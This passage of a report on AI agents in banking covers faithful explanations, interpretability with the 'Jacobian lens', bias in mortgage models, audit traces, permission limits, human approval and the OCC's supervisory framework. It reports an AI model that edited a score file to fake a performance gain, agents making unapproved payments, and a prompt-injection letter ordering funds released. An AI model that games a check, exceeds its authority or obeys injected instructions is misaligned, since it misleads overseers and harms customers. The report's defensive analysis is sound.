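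A faithful explanation can still give useless advice. If several independent rules each require a refusal, the applicant has to satisfy all of them, so an explanation helps only if it covers something she can change under each rule. Of the explanations that gave at least one correct reason in full, 37% would have left the applicant refused even if she had acted on everything the explanation cited. The best current models gave workable explanations for 92% to 99% of refusals with several reasons, but most of the reasoning models tested did much worse when there were four or more reasons.

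The reasons given were correct, so asking another language model to check their correctness did not help. A strong model did find the failures when it checked whether acting on the explanation would work. Telling the model that wrote the explanations to list every rule that applied also helped.

None of these tests involved credit. In a scorecard, enough improvement on one factor can make up for weakness in others, but lenders often add rules for refusing an applicant on a single ground, such as a recent bankruptcy or less than six months in a job. For decisions that use such rules, a bank should follow Arunkumar V's advice to build explanations from the decision rules. It can calculate which changes would lead to approval, have the language model put them into words, and test the changes stated in the finished letter against the rules before sending it.

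### Looking inside the model

When a language model makes the recommendation itself, there are no separate rules to compare with the reasons it gives. Researchers are trying to compare those reasons with the model's internal computation instead.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them through dozens of layers. A single number rarely means anything to a person, but some patterns across many numbers appear when the text concerns a particular concept. Researchers call these patterns interpretable features. They can find them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each list from a few patterns out of a large collection. They then label a pattern by looking at the texts in which it appears.

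Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found features in another way. For every word in the model's vocabulary, they looked for the pattern that makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later in the text. The calculation for layer ℓ is

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

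Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activations at layer ℓ and position *t* in the text, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the activations at the last layer and position *t′*, which is the same as *t* or later. The fraction measures how much a small change in $h_{\ell,t}$ alters $h_{\text{final},t'}$. The average E covers many positions in 1,000 texts, which removes effects specific to one text. Applying the result to the activations at any point gives a ranked list of words. Gurnee and colleagues call this tool the Jacobian lens.

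The lens often shows intermediate steps that the model does not write down. In an example from Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude completes a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in the lens but not in the prompt or the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. This is much better evidence than the word list alone because it shows that the answer depends on the pattern.

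The lens output can also conflict with what the model presents as its work. In a test before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was asked to improve a system's performance score and edited the score file instead. As it entered the false values, the lens showed "manipulation". Such a warning would be useful to a bank when an agent records a check it never carried out.

For the loan memo, an analyst could read the lens at the postcode. If "poor" appeared there, she could replace the pattern for "poor" with the one for "rich" and see whether the recommendation changed. A change would be evidence that the postcode affected the recommendation through an assessment of the area that the memo left out.

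If nothing appeared, the postcode could still have had an effect. The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and Gurnee and colleagues call it an imperfect tool. More importantly, the patterns it reveals account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in these patterns, Claude named French as the language of a Spanish passage but continued the passage in fluent Spanish, because the continuation depended on information that the edit did not reach. When they removed the patterns altogether, Claude still answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. A simple choice between approval and refusal may well not depend on these patterns either.

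### Internal features in financial tasks

Work on financial tasks has so far relied mostly on small open models. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to Google's Gemma models and found a feature for credit and financial risk. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) also used autoencoders that Google DeepMind had already trained and published for one of these models. A credit-risk feature shows that the model distinguishes texts on that subject, but not that the feature affects a lending decision.

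*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) studied decisions directly. Tripathy and Buckmann work at the Bank of England, but the preliminary paper gives their own views. They gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or White Americans. The model approved 27.1% of the applications with names typical of Black Americans and 27.3% of those with names typical of White Americans, a difference well within chance. Inside the model, however, the average difference between the two versions grew from layer to layer until the last, where it almost vanished.

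To test whether this difference could affect decisions, they added multiples of it to the activations for 32 approved applicants with White-associated names. At some middle layers, adding 40 times the average difference turned nearly all the approvals into refusals. Steering refused applicants towards approval had little effect. In another model, Qwen2.5, decisions were more sensitive to steering for applicants with Black-associated names.

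These results show that the model can respond to racial information under artificial conditions, not that it did so in the original decisions. Adding forty times the average difference is a very large intervention. A control test used differences between names from the same racial group and changed far fewer decisions, but those differences were much smaller, so adding multiples of them was a weaker intervention. A random intervention of equal size would be a better control. Sparse autoencoders found no feature for race at the four layers examined, so a bank that relied on them alone might have concluded that the model held no information about race.

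The model in this study could answer only with a single letter indicating approval or refusal, so it gave no reasoning to check. Researchers could test loan memos directly by combining the two methods. They would alter applications to find a factor that changes the recommendation, check whether the memo cites it, and then edit the corresponding internal pattern to see how the edit affects both the recommendation and the memo.

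### Why a rented model stays closed

An analyst needs a model's parameters to calculate the Jacobian lens, and access to its activations to read or change them. A bank that rents a closed model usually has neither, because it sends text to the supplier's computers and receives text back. Anthropic could study Claude because it owns the model. The company has published code for the method and a demonstration on models with public parameters, but the code does not give customers access to Claude's activations.

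A bank could switch to an open model and run it on its own computers, if the model is good enough for the task. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out, the transparency of an AI system depends partly on whether a bank built it, obtained it as an open model or bought it as a closed product. But studying an open model would not explain the decisions of a closed one, since even two open models, Gemma and Qwen2.5, reacted differently to the same kind of intervention. The bank could instead ask its supplier to examine particular decisions, but the supplier would have the same conflict of interest as a bank that explains its own refusals.

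Banks can still use the altered-cue test, because it needs only the model's input and output text. But some suppliers give banks only a summary of the model's reasoning. If the summary of a loan decision does not mention the postcode, the bank cannot tell whether the postcode was missing from the reasoning or only from the summary.

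## Records of what an agent did, and limits on what it may do

A bank that rents a closed model can't examine its activations, but it usually controls the software around the model. That software, sometimes called a harness, assembles everything the model reads and carries out every action the model requests. The bank can therefore record what an agent did, and restrict what it can do, without understanding how the model chooses.

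### What a decision trace has to hold

An ordinary system log would show that the agent in the earlier example froze a customer's account at 14:02 after she paid her builder. It would not show which policy the agent had read. A company blog post, Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), lists three questions that such logs leave open: what the model saw, why it picked a tool, and whose authority it acted under. To deal with the customer's complaint, the bank would need at least these entries:

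| Entry | In the case of the frozen account |
| --- | --- |
| Model version and settings | The supplier's name for the exact version, and the setting that controls randomness |
| Instructions | The full text of the bank's prompt that day |
| Retrieved documents | The search query, every document it returned, and the dates each one was in force |
| Tool calls | Each request, such as the hold, with its details and the reply |
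| Permissions | What the agent could do at that moment, and who had authorised it |
| Approvals | Who approved the hold, when, and what was on the screen |
| Outcome | The hold, the letter, the complaint and the eventual release |

The bank should also keep the model's stated reasoning, but only as a record of what the model wrote. No log is enough to answer Darinor's question about why the model picked a tool, because stated reasoning may omit what influenced the choice.

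The harness should write the trace, because an agent's own account of its work is only generated text. The bank can then check that account against the trace. If the agent's note mentions a check on whether the customer had paid this recipient before, but the trace contains no request for the customer's payment history, the agent never did the check. An employee deciding whether to sign the note can therefore find out whether the agent did the checks it reports, but she still has to judge the note's arguments herself.

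Darinor also recommends storage that the bank controls and the agent cannot rewrite. Suppliers keep logs too, but OpenAI's published default for business software is 30 days, and some contracts provide for no retention at all, so the log would be gone if a customer complained after six weeks. IBM's *Building trustworthy AI agents for compliance*, a vendor's page, warns that auditors can ask about an action up to 12 months afterwards, when the model that took it may no longer exist. Keeping everything also gathers sensitive data about a customer from several systems into one file, so the bank has to decide who may read it and when to delete it.

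In *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, Solozobov (2026) compares how much of the evidence needed for such a record different kinds of system can supply. Rule engines can supply all of it, mixtures of rules and machine learning some of it, and ordinary machine-learning models very little, probably because a record can hold a model's inputs and score but no rule that connects them. An agent's decision is spread over many steps, the evidence is fragmented, and responsibility is ambiguous. The comparison is analytical, not experimental, but the frozen account fits it well. Several steps led to the hold, and the evidence is divided between the case system, the document collection and the harness. Whoever left the old policy in the collection could be at fault, or whoever set up the agent's search.

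A full reconstruction of what an agent did also becomes less likely as the number of systems holding the records grows. If it needs records from five systems, and each independently has a 95% chance of having kept its part, the chance that all five did is only about 77%.

### Replaying the frozen account

With a complete trace, an employee can see from the dates of the retrieved documents that the 2023 policy was no longer in force. She can then run the experiment described earlier in a copy of the bank's systems, restarting the agent just after the policy search 20 times with the old policy and 20 times with the current one. If the agent places a hold in nearly all the runs with the old policy and hardly any with the current one, the bank should repair its search system or remove the old policy from it. If the agent also places a hold in most runs with the current policy, the employee should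 instead look at how it applies policies. If the agent places a hold in few of the runs with the old policy, either the original run was unusual or the copy differs from the system that froze the account.

The recorded replies cover only the path the agent originally took. With the current policy, the agent asks someone to ring the customer, and the trace contains no answer because nobody rang her. Stopping there is enough to show that the hold disappears, but to find out how the case would have ended, the employee would have to invent the customer's answer.

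Replay is even less certain if the supplier has withdrawn the model, because the bank must then use a successor. The runs with the old policy show whether the successor is a reasonable substitute. If it freezes the account in only eight of those 20 runs, its results are weak evidence about the model that made the decision. A bank should therefore replay serious cases promptly or negotiate continued access to old versions.

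None of this shows why the model relied on a document with an old date. The bank can correct the fault without knowing the reason, but it can't infer whether the agent would also rely on an expired fee list or an outdated sanctions list, so it has to test those cases separately.

A trace can also help the bank find other victims, which even a faithful explanation of one customer's case would not do. The bank can search its records for every investigation in which the agent retrieved the 2023 policy. Suppose it finds 1,400 in a month, of which 310 ended in a hold, and 120 of those holds were on payments to known recipients. The bank then has a list of 120 customers whose accounts it may have wrongly frozen, including those who never complained.

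### Limits outside the model

Traces help after something has gone wrong, while limits on an agent's authority restrict the damage beforehand. These limits are more reliable in the payment system than in the prompt. If the prompt forbids payments above £500, a language model will usually comply, but not always. A payment system that rejects any larger request from the agent enforces the limit regardless of what the model writes.

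In Rupawalla's tests at two simulated banks, agents made unapproved payments. A payment system that required a recorded approval for the exact amount and recipient would have rejected all of them. It would not have stopped a payment that a person approved because the agent had misreported the customer's wishes.

A cap on single payments is not enough. The most a faulty agent can lose is

$$\text{cap per payment} \times \text{payments per hour} \times \text{hours until someone stops it}$$

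If an agent can make 40 payments an hour of up to £500 each, and six hours pass before someone notices a problem, the bank could lose £120,000. A daily limit of £5,000 on total payments reduces the possible loss to £5,000. The limit has to cover all agents that can make such payments together, because ten agents with separate limits could lose £50,000 between them.

Narrow permissions work in a similar way. The fraud-alert agent needs to read account histories, search policies and place holds, but not to release holds, close accounts or change a customer's phone number. Withholding those permissions also protects against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read. A fraudster under investigation might send the bank a letter that includes an instruction to release his money. If the agent has no means of releasing money, the instruction will fail even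 if the model follows it.

Limits do not prevent errors that fall within them. In the builder case, the agent had permission to freeze the account, so no cap or permission check would have stopped it. A circuit breaker might have reduced the number of such cases by suspending the agent's power to place holds once it had placed, say, twice as many as usual in an hour. A fault that added only a few holds an hour would not trigger the breaker and would show up, if at all, in daily or weekly totals.

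The bank also needs people who can take over when it switches an agent off. If the agent handles 2,000 alerts a day and an investigator needs half an hour for each, replacing it takes 125 eight-hour shifts a day. A bank that no longer employs those investigators will hesitate to switch the agent off. It could prepare a cruder fallback, such as holding only the largest suspicious transfers until the agent is running again. That fallback will let some fraud through, so the bank should decide on it in advance.

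### Why a hold needs less evidence than a payment

How much a bank has to know about an agent before letting it act depends on what happens if the agent is wrong. Suppose an unnecessary hold lasts at most four hours and costs the bank and the customer £50 together, while releasing a fraudulent transfer costs an unrecoverable £8,000. Suppose also that the bank is willing to lose £1,500 for every 1,000 actions.

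| | Place a four-hour hold | Release a transfer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of one wrong action | £50 | £8,000 |
| Highest acceptable error rate | 3% | About 0.02% |
| Test cases needed, if the agent gets all of them right | About 100 | About 16,000 |

The last row is the number of consecutive correct results the bank would need to be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than the one above it. An afternoon's testing might be enough for holds, but for releases the bank needs either a very large test or another reason for confidence, such as a decision rule that a validator can read.

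An explanation is also more useful when the agent wrongly holds a transfer than when it wrongly releases one. The customer will probably ring the bank about a hold, and an employee can investigate and lift it, whereas the explanation for a release comes after the money has gone.

Reversing a hold in the bank's records doesn't always reverse its consequences. If a hold delays a customer's deposit for a house by four hours, the customer may lose the house. The bank could exempt such payments from automatic holds or send them straight to an employee. It should also make holds expire automatically, so that lifting them doesn't depend on someone remembering to do it.

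An agent can also do irreversible harm by not acting. When it clears an alert on a fraudulent transfer, the money leaves just as it would if the agent had released a hold. Letting an agent place holds but not release them therefore limits its authority less than it seems, unless an employee also checks a sample of the alerts it clears or the bank lets it clear alerts only for small amounts.

### Approval by someone who sees only a summary

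Banks often plan to have an employee approve an agent's important actions. Suppose the agent in the builder case had needed approval for the hold and had sent an employee this summary: the customer transferred £24,000 in three days, compared with a usual £1,500 a month, and bank policy requires a freeze. The figures are right, but the policy required a freeze in 2023 and no longer does.

If the recipient had been new, the current policy would have required a freeze, and the agent could still have sent exactly the same summary. No employee, however expert or careful, could tell from that summary whether the hold was right or wrong.

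Her approval is a real check only if she sees information that did not pass through the agent. Here, that would be the policy with its dates and the customer's earlier payments to the builder, both taken directly from the bank's systems.

A bank can measure whether approval works by mixing cases with known errors into the queue without telling the reviewers which they are, and cancelling those actions before they take effect. The results might look like this:

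| Reviewers see | Rejections of 200 wrong recommendations | Rejections of 200 correct recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's summary | 12 | 10 |
| The summary, the policy and the payment history | 118 | 14 |

When the reviewers see only the summary, they reject wrong and correct recommendations about equally often, so their approval adds little beyond a delay and a signature. The bank could not detect this from its ordinary records, because a 95% approval rate could result from an excellent agent or from reviewers who don't read the cases.

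With the records, the reviewers do much better but still approve 82 of the 200 wrong recommendations. If the agent is wrong in 3% of cases, their review would reduce the error rate to about 1.2%, which may be good enough for holds but not for payments. Reviewers may also see the evidence and not act on it. In an earlier experiment, bank and recruitment staff followed advice that was openly discriminatory.

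### The OCC's framework

The OCC, the main US supervisor of national banks, has adopted a similar approach. Its *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54, 4 November 2026) introduces a framework to help examiners evaluate how banks use AI. Following an executive order, the OCC uses "Super Intelligence" for the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term includes even simple agents that follow fixed rules. The OCC adds that it prepared the document with the help of such technology and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

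The framework is aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems, which the April guidance on model risk had excluded. Its main principle is that a bank's controls could become more intensive as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase. A bank may classify its uses by those consequences, the amount of agency it gives the system and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps employees with drafts.

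The agency had already raised this idea in June 2024, when Michael Hsu, then its acting head, described AI as moving from an input to human decisions, to a co-pilot, to an agent. He said that the risks of weak controls increase steeply along the way, and that banks should have proper controls in place before each new phase, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024). The framework uses the weaker words "could" and "may" where Hsu used "should".

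The framework has 16 components under six pillars. The last column applies each pillar to the fraud-alert agent:

| Pillar | Subject | Fraud-alert agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Which actions the agent may take | It may place a hold but not release one |
| Risk | What happens if an action is wrong | An honest customer can't pay, or a fraudster keeps the money |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Narrow permissions, and approval for long holds |
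| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable | A named manager in the fraud department |
| Resilience | How the bank detects, contains and repairs failures | A circuit breaker, and investigators who can take over |
| Assurance | What shows that the controls still work | Planted errors, stored traces and audits |

In its discussion of resilience, the OCC recognises that an agent can run normally in the technical sense while taking harmful actions, as National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* notes. Monitoring that checks only whether the system is running would not have detected a problem with the agent that froze the account.

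The framework also sketches four tiers of risk, which Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out with examples:

| Tier | Typical profile | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, critical | Acts directly, with little or no human involvement; hard to reverse; large effect on customers or finances | Autonomous payments, real-time credit decisions, release of fraud holds |
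| 2, high | Acts directly or strongly influences decisions, while people monitor it | AI-assisted underwriting, messages to customers, decisions on money-laundering alerts |
| 3, moderate | Supports decisions, with mandatory human approval; reversible; limited sensitive data | Summaries of documents for credit memos, research |
| 4, low | No direct action and no exposure to customer or financial data | General questions from employees, other productivity tools |

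The examples reflect the difference between holds and payments. Releasing a fraud hold is in the top tier, while placing one is not among the examples. Help with writing code appears in both the second and fourth tiers, and belongs in the second if it is for changes to internal code or to data access.

One weakness of the tiers is that a bank can lower an agent's apparent risk by adding an approval step. An agent that decides on alerts under supervision might be in Tier 2, but if an employee must click "approve" each time, the bank could argue for Tier 3. The OCC cautions against reducing the human role to "a nominal click", and Crowell & Moring conclude that banks may need records to substantiate the oversight their risk assessments rely on. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), a reviewer may need expertise, information,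 capacity and authority, and a high volume of approvals can undermine the check. A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary lacks the necessary information, and neither training nor more time will supply it.

Explainability is one of several factors in the tiering, alongside reversibility, autonomy and the sensitivity of the data. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), examiners can consider whether someone can trace an output to a rationale sufficient for legal obligations such as "adverse action notices", the letters that explain a refusal of credit. Taken alone, "rationale" could include a justification that had nothing to do with the output. Regulation B rules this out for refused loans by requiring the reasons that actually counted, but it is much less clear what would be a sufficient rationale for freezing an account.

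The passages on records are more concrete. According to a second National Law Review article, they cover keeping enough records to reconstruct an agent's significant actions, and procedures for suspending systems and reversing harmful actions. After a failure, a bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each and have someone independently verify that it has remedied the harm. Searching for other customers affected by the 2023 policy would be the first of these steps.

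Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) quotes the suggestion that a bank define an agent's boundaries "in terms that can be tested". "May hold transfers for up to four hours" would meet that standard, unlike "helps with fraud investigations". Activity outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. This covers the agent in Rupawalla's tests that moved a customer's money before asking him. Crowell & Moring suggest that banks consider whether they can compare their logs with what each agent had permission to do. This comparison would flag unauthorised payments, but not the hold on the builder's customer, because the agent had permission to place it.

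The framework is not binding. The OCC says that it sets no supervisory expectations and that banks need not use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Since 2 November, examiners can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that a bank has to correct, only for an actual violation of law or an imprudent practice that creates material financial risk. An examiner who finds that approval has become a formality can therefore raise the problem, but usually can't compel the bank to fix it on that ground alone.

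The document will probably still influence banks. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that it shows what examiners may consider, and a bank that can't answer their questions is in an awkward position even if it isn't required to answer. Law firms that advise banks have an interest in saying so, but examiners had already begun asking these questions.

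### What supervisors are asking

Three weeks before the framework appeared, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC were already questioning banks about agents, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). They wanted to know:

- what limits banks place on these systems
- how banks monitor and approve the systems' actions
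- whether banks can track and audit an agent's decisions
- what prevents an agent from exceeding its authority
- whether people are still involved in key decisions
- how a bank can shut an autonomous system down

A bank could answer all of these questions without knowing how the model works. The report relies on unnamed sources, who said regulators were still gathering information and not yet telling banks what to do. The agencies declined to comment.

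European supervisors have focused on recovery. Euro-area banks have had to map where they and their suppliers use AI and make sure they can switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. One of Reuters's sources said significant gaps remained at some firms. In the UK, supervisors are encouraging the largest banks to examine emergency systems that are entirely independent of their main technology, but they intend to work with the industry rather than introduce new requirements.

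Existing UK duties apply to agents. According to Deloitte's *Agentic AI in Banking*, these duties require a bank to show that its automated decisions produce fair outcomes, and to give named individuals practical ways to oversee, challenge and constrain the agents operating in their name. A bank would not meet the second requirement if the manager accountable for its fraud-alert agent couldn't suspend it, or couldn't find out what it did last week. Singapore's AI guidelines, described earlier, also apply to agents.

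### Use is not evidence of success

Some banks, such as BNY and Capital One, already keep people involved in their agents' work, as do some firms in the Bank of England's 2026 survey. This is evidence that the controls exist, but it doesn't show how often those people reject a wrong action or what they see when they decide.

Deloitte says that, in its experience, some banks build agents first and try to add controls later, usually when the pressure to expand is greatest. It names no banks and gives no numbers, and it sells help with putting controls in first. The order does matter for traces, because a bank can't go back and record which policy an agent read last March, though it can tighten a permission at any time.

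A bank could produce better evidence by testing itself. It could report the share of planted errors that reviewers reject, the time between an order to stop an agent and the agent's last action, and the share of old cases that an outsider can reconstruct from the trace alone. The number of forbidden requests that the payment system blocked is harder to interpret. A count of zero could mean that the agent never made a forbidden request, or that nobody had connected the control. The bank can check by sending a forbidden request itself.
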